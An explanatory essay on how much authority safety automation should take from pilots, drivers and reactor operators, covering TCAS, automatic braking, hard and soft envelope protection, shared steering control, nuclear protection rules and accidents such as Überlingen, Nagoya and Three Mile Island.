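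The recovery also has to change. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, and a light aircraft may not be able to outclimb a ridge, so the system evaluates left and right turns as well as climbs. LeClair and colleagues tested a prototype for 61.3 hours over 53 flights, with few nuisance activations. The prototype avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. These results are promising, but the evidence is still much weaker than that for the F-16 system.

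Loss of cabin pressure can disable everyone on board at once. At an airliner's cruising altitude, people without oxygen may have less than a minute of useful consciousness. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus, and the crew misunderstood the warning and passed out. The autopilot followed its programmed route to Greece and circled until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. The autopilot worked throughout, but it had no authority to descend without a command from the crew.

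Some aircraft can now start an emergency descent without pilot input. If cabin pressure fails at high altitude while the autopilot is engaged, certain Gulfstream business jets turn off their route and descend to breathable air. The Airbus A350 warns its crew first and starts the descent if they do not respond. In both cases the pilots can take over again when they are able to, and the descent gives them the oxygen they need to do so.

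Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can land an aircraft without the pilot's help. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport based on the weather, remaining fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button.

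Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers on board. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to the operator, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but left the system in control because they did not know how the emergency would develop. The landing therefore shows that Autoland can land an aircraft outside a test, though it was not a rescue of an incapacitated pilot. It also shows an unusual use of human authority, because two capable pilots could have overridden the system and chose not to.

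### Two crews and one manoeuvre

An airliner's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) can only advise the pilot to climb or descend. It locates nearby aircraft by sending them radio interrogations and reading their replies. If the threatening aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he could not see what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided about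 half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

Unlike the fighter pilots who fly into the ground, the Tupolev's crew responded quickly, but they had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Inagaki explains that a pilot may disregard a TCAS advisory when sure that it is wrong, but that doing the opposite is especially dangerous because TCAS coordinates its advice to the two aircraft. Descending would have been safe for the Tupolev if the 757 had climbed. Neither crew could judge its own manoeuvre without knowing what the other would do, and only TCAS had issued instructions to both.

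This is an awkward case for the idea that the pilot must be in command. Each crew had final authority over its own aircraft, but safety depended on a pair of actions that no human controlled. The controller might have coordinated them, but he lacked the information to do so.

After the accident, international rules made it clearer that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even when a controller gives a conflicting instruction. Engineers also improved the software's ability to detect when one aircraft is not complying and to reverse the advisory to the other. Pilots still had to carry out the advisories themselves.

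Airbus then automated the manoeuvre, starting with the A380 in 2009 and later extending the function to its other airliners. If the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, it flies the required climb or descent and then returns towards the selected altitude. If the pilot is flying by hand, the display shows the required manoeuvre and the pilot must fly it. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

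Automatic execution removes the delay and the risk that a startled pilot will pull too hard. It also makes following TCAS the default. A crew in the Tupolev's position would have to disconnect the autopilot to obey the controller, so a moment's confusion would leave the aircraft climbing as TCAS instructed. But a crew convinced that the controller was right could still disconnect the autopilot. Automatic execution also does not help when the autopilot is already off, and it does not guarantee what the other aircraft will do.

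The Air Force's equivalent for fighters goes further. The aircraft continually exchange possible escape manoeuvres and agree on a combination, and the system takes control only at the last possible moment, according to Air Force Magazine. It can choose from nine manoeuvres, including one that locks the controls so that a pilot already on a safe path cannot turn into the other aircraft. This closes the gap exposed at Überlingen, but every aircraft involved needs the equipment and a fast, secure data link. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the lack of such a link was delaying a combined air and ground collision-avoidance system, although flight tests in 2017 had been successful.

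### Cars that brake for the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the car is approaching it. Dividing the distance by the approach speed gives the time to collision. As this time falls, a typical system warns the driver, then brakes lightly or prepares the brakes, and finally brakes hard. The driver can usually override it by steering or by pressing the accelerator firmly. Once the car has stopped, the system holds the brakes briefly and then leaves the driver to take over.

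Carmakers cannot simply copy the fighter system and wait until the driver has no way out. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car closing at speed $v$ must start braking at a time to collision of at least

$$t = \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 30 km/h, a driver braking hard at 8 m/s² must start at least 0.5 s before the car would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. At 100 km/h, the driver must start at least 1.7 s before. Swerving takes roughly the same time at any speed, because the car only has to move sideways by about its own width. Moving 1.8 m with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² takes just under 0.8 s.

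An automatic braking system can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car at 30 km/h, but not above about 45 km/h. If it waits until 0.8 s before impact at 100 km/h, the car still hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h. To avoid the collision, it has to brake almost a second earlier, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. At such speeds, designers must choose between a system that brakes too late to prevent some crashes and one that sometimes brakes when the driver has the situation under control.

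Even so, the systems prevent many crashes. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without the equipment. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often, and cars with a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. The difference suggests that much of the benefit comes from braking for drivers who do not respond to the warning. It is only a rough measure of that benefit, because the two kinds of system were on different models and people who paid extra for safety equipment may have driven more carefully anyway.

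A larger study found a similar effect in newer cars. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, between carmakers and the American government, estimated that automatic braking reduced such crashes by 46% in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The estimated reduction for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was only 9%. Police-reported crashes leave out many minor collisions, so some of the crashes counted as prevented may have happened as minor collisions that nobody reported, which is still a large improvement for the people in the cars.

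In April 2024, the United States road safety agency issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The vehicles must avoid hitting one ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. At that speed, a car approaching a stationary vehicle has to brake while its driver could still swerve. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that cars would brake far earlier than drivers expect, and in January 2025 it asked a federal court to overturn the rule.

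## Systems that limit or correct what the human is doing

An automatic brake does something that the driver should have done but didn't. Other systems respond to a driver or pilot who is doing the wrong thing, such as steering into a lane where a faster car is approaching. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls the first kind of failure omission-like and the second commission-like. After an omission, the machine can usually act without conflicting input from the human, but to stop a harmful action it has to oppose someone who is actively in control and may have a good reason for what they are doing.

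### Inferring what the driver is about to do

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used probability theory to compare a machine that warns the driver with one that takes authority and acts. In what they call case α, the driver fails to take a needed action, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. In case β, the driver is about to take a harmful action, such as changing lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind.

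In case β, the computer watches the driver first. The driver is either about to change lanes (A) or not (NA), and the computer has to infer which, for example from how often the driver glances at the side mirror. If it detects an intended lane change, it checks whether the next lane is safe (S) or unsafe (U) for that manoeuvre. Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, so $P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{S})$ is the probability that it judges a safe lane to be unsafe. It intervenes only if it judges both “A” and “U”. It can go wrong in four ways:

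| Error | Probability | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an intended lane change | $P(\text{“NA”}\mid \text{A})$ | An unsafe lane change goes ahead |
| Detects an intention that the driver does not have | $P(\text{“A”}\mid \text{NA})$ | Unnecessary intervention |
| Misses the danger | $P(\text{“S”}\mid \text{U})$ | An unsafe lane change goes ahead |
| Detects a danger that does not exist | $P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{S})$ | The system opposes a safe lane change |

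The computer can intervene with a warning, with soft protection or with hard protection. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can overcome it by pushing harder. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. If BO means that the driver breaks off the lane change, and the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing an accident when the lane change is unsafe are

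$$P_w = P(\text{“A”}\mid \text{A})\,P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{U})\,P(\text{BO}\mid \text{warning})$$
$$P_{sp} = P(\text{“A”}\mid \text{A})\,P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{U})\,P(\text{BO}\mid \text{soft protection})$$
$$P_{hp} = P(\text{“A”}\mid \text{A})\,P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{U})$$

Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it does not depend on the driver's cooperation. If the computer never made mistakes, there would be no safety reason to choose another system. But all three systems wrongly oppose a safe lane change with the same probability, $P(\text{“A”}\mid \text{A})\,P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{S})$, and the mistake is more serious with hard protection because it prevents the lane change, whereas the driver can ignore a wrong warning or push through a stiff wheel.

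The order is different when the driver doesn't intend to change lanes. An unnecessary warning is annoying, but drivers may never notice that the wheel has become stiff or stopped responding, because they aren't trying to turn it.

The formulas for case α have the same form, but the computer's task is easier because it can detect whether the driver is pressing the brake. In case β it has to infer the driver's intention early. Waiting would reduce mistakes but leave less time to respond, as with the engine alert. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that designers can reduce false alarms much, because drivers differ in skill and in how they see risk, so one driver can accept a gap that another considers dangerous.

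### When blocking is worth it

The following example uses invented numbers. Drivers start 10,000 lane changes, of which 100 are unsafe and would end in a collision. The computer detects 90% of intended lane changes and 90% of unsafe lanes, and misclassifies 4% of safe lanes as unsafe. Drivers abandon the lane change 60% of the time after a warning and 70% of the time when the steering wheel stiffens.

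| | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 100 | 49 | 57 | 81 |
| Safe lane changes wrongly opposed, out of 9,900 | 356 | 356 | 356 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 4%, hard protection blocks more than four safe lane changes for every unsafe one, because most lane changes are safe.

Inagaki and Sheridan do not put a loss on these outcomes, so their model does not determine when blocking is worth its cost. Adding losses gives a condition. Let $u$ be the share of lane changes that are unsafe, $L$ the loss from a collision, and $B$ the extra loss when the system blocks a safe lane change instead of only resisting it. Hard protection is better than soft protection if

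$$u\,P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{U})\,[1-P(\text{BO}\mid \text{soft protection})]\,L > (1-u)\,P(\text{“U”}\mid \text{S})\,B$$

In the example, hard protection is better only if a collision is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongly blocked lane change. It easily is if the blocked driver only gets stuck behind a lorry. But if one wrongly blocked lane change in ten caused an equally bad crash, soft protection would be better.

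The condition still leaves out a case in which the computer correctly judges a lane change unsafe but should not block it. Inagaki (稲垣) imagines a tanker full of petrol braking so suddenly that the driver behind cannot stop in time. A car is approaching in the next lane, but the driver would rather risk a collision with it than hit the tanker. With hard protection, the car carries straight on towards the tanker while the driver turns the wheel harder and wonders what is happening. The model has no state for this case because it represents only whether the lane change is dangerous, not whether staying in the lane is worse.

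### Airbus and Boeing

Car designers borrowed the distinction between soft and hard systems from aviation (Muslim and Itoh, 2020, *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*). In aviation, the argument is about the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

The computers on the Airbus A320 and its successors normally apply hard limits. However far the pilot moves the stick, the aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g with the flaps up, or raise the wing to an angle at which it would stall. The first two limits match because a level turn at 67 degrees of bank takes about 2.5 g.

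On the Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the bank angle passes about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by turning it harder. The column also becomes heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall. These are soft limits, like those Billings favoured on the MD-11.

Airbus's stated philosophy is that automation should keep the aircraft within its normal envelope but let the pilot use the whole safe envelope in extraordinary circumstances. Boeing's is that the pilot has final authority over operating the aeroplane. Both companies want pilots to get the most out of the aircraft in an emergency, but they disagree about who should have final authority at the limit of the safe envelope. Some emergencies don't take the aircraft to that limit. For example, Billings cites a crew who banked 50 degrees to avoid a collision, which either design would have allowed.

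The case for letting pilots exceed the load limit depends on the strength that engineers build in above it. An airliner must carry 2.5 g without lasting damage and 1.5 times that load, or 3.75 g, for a few seconds without breaking. At loads between these, a pilot may be able to avoid hitting the ground by accepting damage to the aircraft. By the pull-up formula used for the F-16, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s needs about 365 m to level off at 2.5 g, but only about 220 m at 3.5 g. If it has 300 m left, a hard limit of 2.5 g will cause it to crash.

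Supporters of soft limits cite the China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985, reached about 5 g during the recovery and landed with permanently bent wings. They argue that a hard limit could have made it crash. But it levelled off at 9,500 feet, so a gentler pull might have been enough, and a hard bank limit might have stopped it from rolling over.

Airbus argues that a pilot in trouble can pull the stick fully back and immediately get the most that the aircraft can safely give. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to find the limit by feel while frightened and short of time, and may pull too gently or stall. When an A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, American investigators concluded that the protections had let the captain pull fully back without risk of stalling. They also found that the software had damped his nose-up commands just before the aircraft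 touched the water. Hard limits can do worse harm when false sensor data triggers them.

### Slips and mistakes

Inagaki (稲垣) usefully bases the choice between hard and soft protection on whether the machine can detect that people are not doing what they mean to do. Psychologists call this error a slip, as distinct from a mistake, in which people correctly carry out a bad plan.

Inagaki's example of a slip is a driver in a car park who means to brake but stamps on the accelerator. A device that detects the car park and the hard push on the pedal can cut the power and apply the brakes. This hard protection is easy to defend because hardly anyone wants full acceleration in a car park. In a lane change towards an approaching car, however, the driver may not have seen the car, may have judged it far enough away, or may be avoiding something ahead. Because the machine cannot determine which, Inagaki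 recommends soft protection for lane changes and accepts that some mistaken drivers will then crash.

The same test separates the limits that Airbus treats alike. A pilot trying to climb has little reason to exceed the stalling angle of attack, because pulling harder beyond it reduces lift. But a pilot facing a mountain may well want to exceed 2.5 g, since pulling harder would still make the aircraft pull up more sharply. A hard limit on angle of attack is therefore easier to justify than one on load.

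### Warning, resisting and blocking in a simulator

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan have tested warnings and both kinds of protection on drivers in simulators. In one experiment with cars hidden in the driver's blind spot, blocking the lane change prevented more collisions than a warning or a stiffer steering wheel. The warning and the stiffer wheel did about equally well, which suggests that drivers who ignore a warning will often push through resistance too.

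In the second of three further experiments in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh had 40 drivers, in four groups of ten, each make four hazardous lane changes. One group had no assistance. For another, the wheel became much harder to turn. A third had automatic steering that disconnected the wheel from the tyres until the danger had passed, though the driver still controlled the speed. The last group had an adaptive system that blocked the lane change only when the other car was in the blind spot, and otherwise stiffened the wheel by an amount that depended on the other car's position.

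| System | Collisions in 40 lane changes |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 27 |
| Stiffer wheel | 10 |
| Adaptive: resists or blocks | 5 |
| Automatic steering: blocks | 0 |

All three systems helped a great deal, but the differences between them are less certain. With only ten drivers in a group, chance could just about explain the gap between five collisions and none. The simulator also favoured blocking, because drivers could not see into the blind spot even by turning their heads, so they could not check for themselves whether the system was right.

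The first experiment, with 48 drivers, used hazards that the systems could not fully handle. The systems covered only the blind spot, so in some trials they did not detect a car approaching fast from further back. In other trials, the driver or the system broke off a lane change to avoid a car in the blind spot, and the car ahead then stopped suddenly. In these trials, drivers had 39 collisions in 96 lane changes with the stiffer wheel and 43 with automatic steering, so the large advantage of blocking had disappeared. The drivers had assumed that the systems were completely reliable, and Muslim and Itoh blame many of the collisions on drivers overestimating what the systems could do.

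Drivers with automatic steering also turned the wheel further during interventions than those with the stiffer wheel, and rated their trust in the system lower. Muslim and Itoh take the larger movements as a sign that drivers understood the stiffer wheel better. Because the steering wheel was disconnected from the tyres, these movements did not affect the car's path, but they could do so when the driver got the steering back. A later version of the system sounded an alarm and allowed three seconds before it returned the steering to the driver.

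In the third experiment, 42 drivers used the adaptive system over a month. On the first day, without the system, they had 77 collisions in 168 hazardous lane changes. They had 26 on their first day with it, and then 8 and 0 after practical training. This is encouraging, but no group practised the same hazards without the system or the training, so some of the improvement may come from drivers learning what to expect in the simulator.

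Inagaki and Sheridan report earlier experiments in which the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane change, even though it was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want. However, drivers in the blind-spot experiment accepted blocking about as readily as the stiffer steering wheel.

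### Steering together

A system that blocks a lane change suddenly takes authority from the driver. In haptic shared control, a motor instead adds a gentle force to the driver's own on the steering wheel. The driver can feel this force and follow or overcome it, and the wheel stays connected to the tyres throughout.

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, set out a debate that they had held in front of students at Delft for ten years. Abbink argues that as long as drivers are responsible for what an imperfect system does, they should share control with it. Drivers whose hands are on the wheel can feel what the system is trying to do and notice when it reaches its limits. They also keep practising. When they disagree, they can correct the steering without switching the system off, and the system can learn from the correction.

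His best evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over control ran off it. De Winter replies that the experiment was a rare combination of a total sensor failure, the worst possible moment and drivers who did not understand the system's limits. This is a fair point about how often such crashes happen, but not about how well drivers cope when the automation does fail this way.

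De Winter thinks that sharing control gives up most of the benefit of automation. In one simulator study, guidance forces on the wheel reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 cm to 7.4 cm, and they drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. He also expects the driver and the system to steer against each other when the driver wants to change lanes and the system is steering to stay in the lane. Software that infers the driver's intentions could reduce these conflicts, but it will sometimes be wrong. If the forces annoy drivers, they may switch the system off.

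For emergencies, de Winter uses a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which the automation steered around a pedestrian. Sharing control led to collisions even when the automation was right, because avoiding the pedestrian still depended partly on the driver. He then supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He calculates the following results from the study's collision rates.

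| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

De Winter adds that automation alone would still do better if it steered wrongly a quarter of the time, causing 250 collisions per 1,000 emergencies. For strong guidance to cause more collisions than that, given the 55 in the table, drivers would have to crash in about 86% of the emergencies in which it steered them the wrong way. They could then hardly ever correct it, although the ability to correct the machine is the main reason for sharing control. Weak guidance is easier to correct but gives much less protection when the machine is right. The calculation therefore makes a good case against sharing control in a sudden emergency, if the automation is right about as often as he supposes.

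Petermeijer, whose job was to settle the debate, thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the surroundings are. Trading control works on a motorway, where the system can usually give plenty of notice, and for emergency braking, where it is fairly easy to tell that a crash is coming and that braking hard is the right response. Sharing control is better when the system may reach its limits without warning, as in moderately complex traffic. He also points out that little evidence supports Abbink's claim that hands on the wheel keep drivers attentive to the road. In a test-track study in which both kinds of system steered too close to a parked car, drivers preferred sharing control, even though the wheel resisted their corrections.

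A system can also use the two methods in sequence. In *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems*, Muslim and Itoh (2018) propose a system that begins by guiding the driver and increases the force as the danger grows. The driver keeps final authority up to what they call the authority threshold, beyond which the system takes over in a way that the driver may not be able to reverse. The growing force makes the takeover less of a surprise, but an emergency may not leave enough time for these stages. Muslim and Itoh leave open where the threshold should be and acknowledge that they have not tested the proposal experimentally.

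They suggest that even hard protection may be compatible with human-centred automation, because the driver still controls the speed while the machine steers. This is not very convincing, because the conflict is over where the car should go, and the driver has no control over that until the machine releases the steering. Hard protection against an unsafe lane change may well be justified, but as an exception to the strict reading.

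### The pilot and the autopilot at Nagoya

When a human and a machine control the same vehicle with different goals, each can correct for the other's inputs as if they were errors. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya in Japan when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. With the autopilot engaged in that mode, he kept pushing the control column forward to land. Inagaki explains that the crew knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. The autopilot counteracted the first officer's push as a disturbance, and he pushed harder because the aircraft was not descending as it should.

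The pilot and the autopilot were not moving the same control, whereas in haptic steering they would have been. The column moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, while the autopilot slowly tilted the whole tailplane the other way. The pilot could feel that the column was heavy but could not tell from it what the autopilot was doing. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the tailplane stayed tilted almost fully towards a climb. Engine thrust then increased, the nose rose steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

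The A300-600R did not have the A320's hard limits, and the pilots were formally in command throughout because they could have switched the autopilot off at any time. But the override was a separate switch from the control the pilot was using. Soft protection lets a pilot overcome the system by pushing hard enough, whereas at Nagoya pushing on the control column made the autopilot tilt the tailplane further, the opposite of what the pilot wanted. Airbus had already designed a change that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

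## Keeping the human in charge by adding time

A pilot and an autopilot can work against each other only when both have to act in the same few seconds. Designers can sometimes avoid this conflict by letting the machine act first, but only to bring the system to a state in which waiting does no harm. People then make the remaining decisions at their own pace. They detect, diagnose, decide and act no faster than before, but $T$, the time available, grows from seconds to minutes or hours.

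Nuclear power plants are the clearest example. The strict reading of human-centred automation does not apply there during the first minutes of a serious accident.

### Shutdown and the heat that remains

In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When pressure, temperature or power goes outside set limits, the protection system cuts the current, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, stopping the chain reaction. Designers typically install four separate sets of sensors and require two to agree, so that one faulty set can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. Operators can also start a shutdown at any time, but they cannot reverse the rods partway through their fall.

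A reactor that has shut down still isn't safe to leave alone, because the radioactive products of fission go on giving off heat. A standard approximation for this decay heat, as a share of full power, is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} \approx 0.066\,\left[\,t^{-0.2}-(t+\tau)^{-0.2}\,\right]$$

where $t$ is the number of seconds since shutdown and $\tau$ the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year of operation, the share is about 4% ten seconds after shutdown, 1.3% after half an hour and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW, 1.3% is still nearly 40 MW, enough to boil away the cooling water and melt the fuel if nothing replaces the water.

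The plant therefore also starts its emergency cooling automatically. Pumps send water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the core. If the reactor is losing coolant, other pumps inject more.

### Half an hour without operators

Regulators use the safety analysis to set how long this automatic response must last before the plant may depend on people. In that analysis, engineers calculate how an accident would unfold. Under what is often called the 30-minute rule, they must assume that the operators do nothing useful for the first half hour. If the calculated accident damages the core within that time, the designers must add automatic equipment or change the plant.

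| Who sets the rule | How long the plant must manage without operators |
|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | A "justified period", with no number |
| Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association | 30 minutes from the start of the event; any earlier action needs its own justification |
| Britain | Automatic protection for faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes |
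| Canada, for new plants | 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere, counted from a clear indication that the operator must act |
| United States | No single figure; the time depends on the event and the action |

When the period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If an alarm sounds five minutes after a pipe breaks, the European rule leaves the crew 25 minutes and the Canadian rule leaves them 30.

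American practice is the most permissive of these. After a large pipe break, some older American plants rely on operators to switch the emergency pumps to another water source when the first tank runs low, which can happen in about 20 minutes. Owners must show that crews can do this in time. The ten-minute practice that the National Research Council described is another sign that 30 minutes is a convention.

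The best-known numbers behind the convention come from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The numbers are estimates of the chance that a control room crew would still not have diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time.

| Time since the event became apparent | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed it |
|---|---|
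| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, half an hour is a sensible point at which to start relying on people. The risk falls tenfold in the ten minutes before that point, but takes another thirty minutes to fall tenfold again. The estimates rest largely on expert judgement and cover only diagnosis, so people need additional time to carry out the response.

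A designer can sometimes meet the rule without adding an automatic decision. In a steam generator tube rupture, the emergency that Inagaki and his colleagues simulated, leaking water can force open the safety valves, which vent to the outside air. Designers of the EPR, a large European reactor, chose injection pumps whose maximum pressure is below the valves' opening pressure. The pumps therefore cannot force the valves open while the crew works out which steam generator is leaking.

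The rule limits what engineers may assume, but operators can still use the controls in the first 30 minutes. An analysis that assumes they do nothing useful can be too optimistic if they do something harmful.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within about ten seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant poured out. Two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost coolant.

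Less than three minutes later, the operators shut off one of those pumps and cut back the flow from the other because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had learned in training to fear filling it completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The plant actually had too little water. The level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and water was flowing towards the open valve at the top of the pressuriser, but the operators took the rise to mean that the plant had too much water.

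A light on the control panel made this harder to discover, because it went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind.

The crew had far more than half an hour. The top of the core stayed underwater for more than an hour and a half after the accident began. The leak continued for two hours and 22 minutes, until the backup valve was closed after someone from the next shift had arrived and looked at the readings afresh. By then the fuel was badly damaged, and about half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on.

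Swain and Guttmann's table gives a crew about one chance in 10,000 of being wrong after an hour. An earlier event makes it hard to believe that this crew was simply the one in 10,000. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut off the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor had been at only 9% power, it suffered no damage. Both crews had made the mistake that their training and instruments encouraged. Extra time reduces errors caused by haste, but a crew convinced of a wrong explanation may use that time to do more damage.

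The strict reading also works badly here, because the operators had final authority over the cooling system and the outcome would have been better if they had not. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of this design to keep the emergency water on, in most cases for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Operators could still turn the water off, but they now needed a measurement to do so, not just an interpretation. Plants also added direct indications of valve position and procedures for keeping the core cool before crews know what has gone wrong.

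The International Atomic Energy Agency now requires designs to prevent operator actions that could make the protection system ineffective, without counteracting correct actions. This is the right aim, but the machine has to distinguish correct actions from harmful ones, as with hard protection in a car.

### From half an hour to three days

Passive cooling extends the period much further. It relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of warm water instead of powered pumps. Absorbing all the decay heat of the 3,000 MW reactor by heating and boiling water from 20°C would take about 34 tonnes of water for the first half hour and about 1,400 tonnes for the first three days. Three days is 144 times as long but needs only about 42 times as much water, because the decay heat keeps falling.

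Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which operates in China and the United States, has a tank above its steel containment vessel that holds nearly 3,000 tonnes of water. The water runs down the outside of the vessel and cools it by evaporating. Westinghouse designed the plant to cool itself for 72 hours with no operator action and no mains or diesel power, after which people have to refill the tank. NuScale, an American company, claims that its much smaller reactor, which sits in a pool, can cool itself indefinitely.

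Passive systems still need valves to open and stay open. Unit 1 at Fukushima had a passive condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps, and it started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. Operators soon stopped it because it was cooling the reactor faster than their procedures allowed, then switched part of it on and off to control the rate. It was off when the tsunami cut the power. The crew could no longer see the state of its valves, and for hours managers believed it was working. The limit on the cooling rate was reasonable in ordinary conditions, so stopping the condenser was more defensible than the decision at Three Mile Island, but the reactor melted down within hours.

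### Ten seconds in a car

Conditional driving automation applies the same idea on a much smaller scale. The car drives itself on certain roads and the driver may do something else, but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the main international rule for such cars, covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to the United Nations, it has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h.

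For a planned handover, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it makes the request as soon as it detects the problem. A fixed sequence then follows.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, switches off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
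| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger, with a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel |
| 10 s or later | If the driver has not taken over, starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre: switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Once it has stopped | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it away |

The car may begin stopping sooner only after a severe failure. A system that can go faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so it can reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in fast traffic.

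Inagaki, of the University of Tsukuba, notes in a set of slides that a car travels 333 m in 10 s at 120 km/h. At the full 130 km/h, it travels 361 m in the 10 s before the manoeuvre begins and at least another 163 m while braking. The system has to keep the car in its lane and avoid other vehicles throughout, so the distance is less alarming than it would be if nobody were driving.

Ten seconds is well above most measured takeover times. Under the lognormal assumption used for the older drivers in Körber's experiment, about one in 600 would need longer. But across a million requests, that would leave more than 1,600 drivers who had not taken over in time, not counting any who were asleep.

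The car must also check that the driver is awake before a takeover is needed. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 s. If it has not, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request after at most 15 s. A driver who passed out just after giving both signs could therefore travel for 55 s, or 2 km at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop.

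### When the car has no time to ask

Some hazards leave too little time for this sequence. The regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches that limit about 130 m from a stationary obstacle, a distance it would cover in 3.6 s at that speed. The system then brakes as hard as necessary, or steers around the obstacle if it can do so safely, without asking anyone first.

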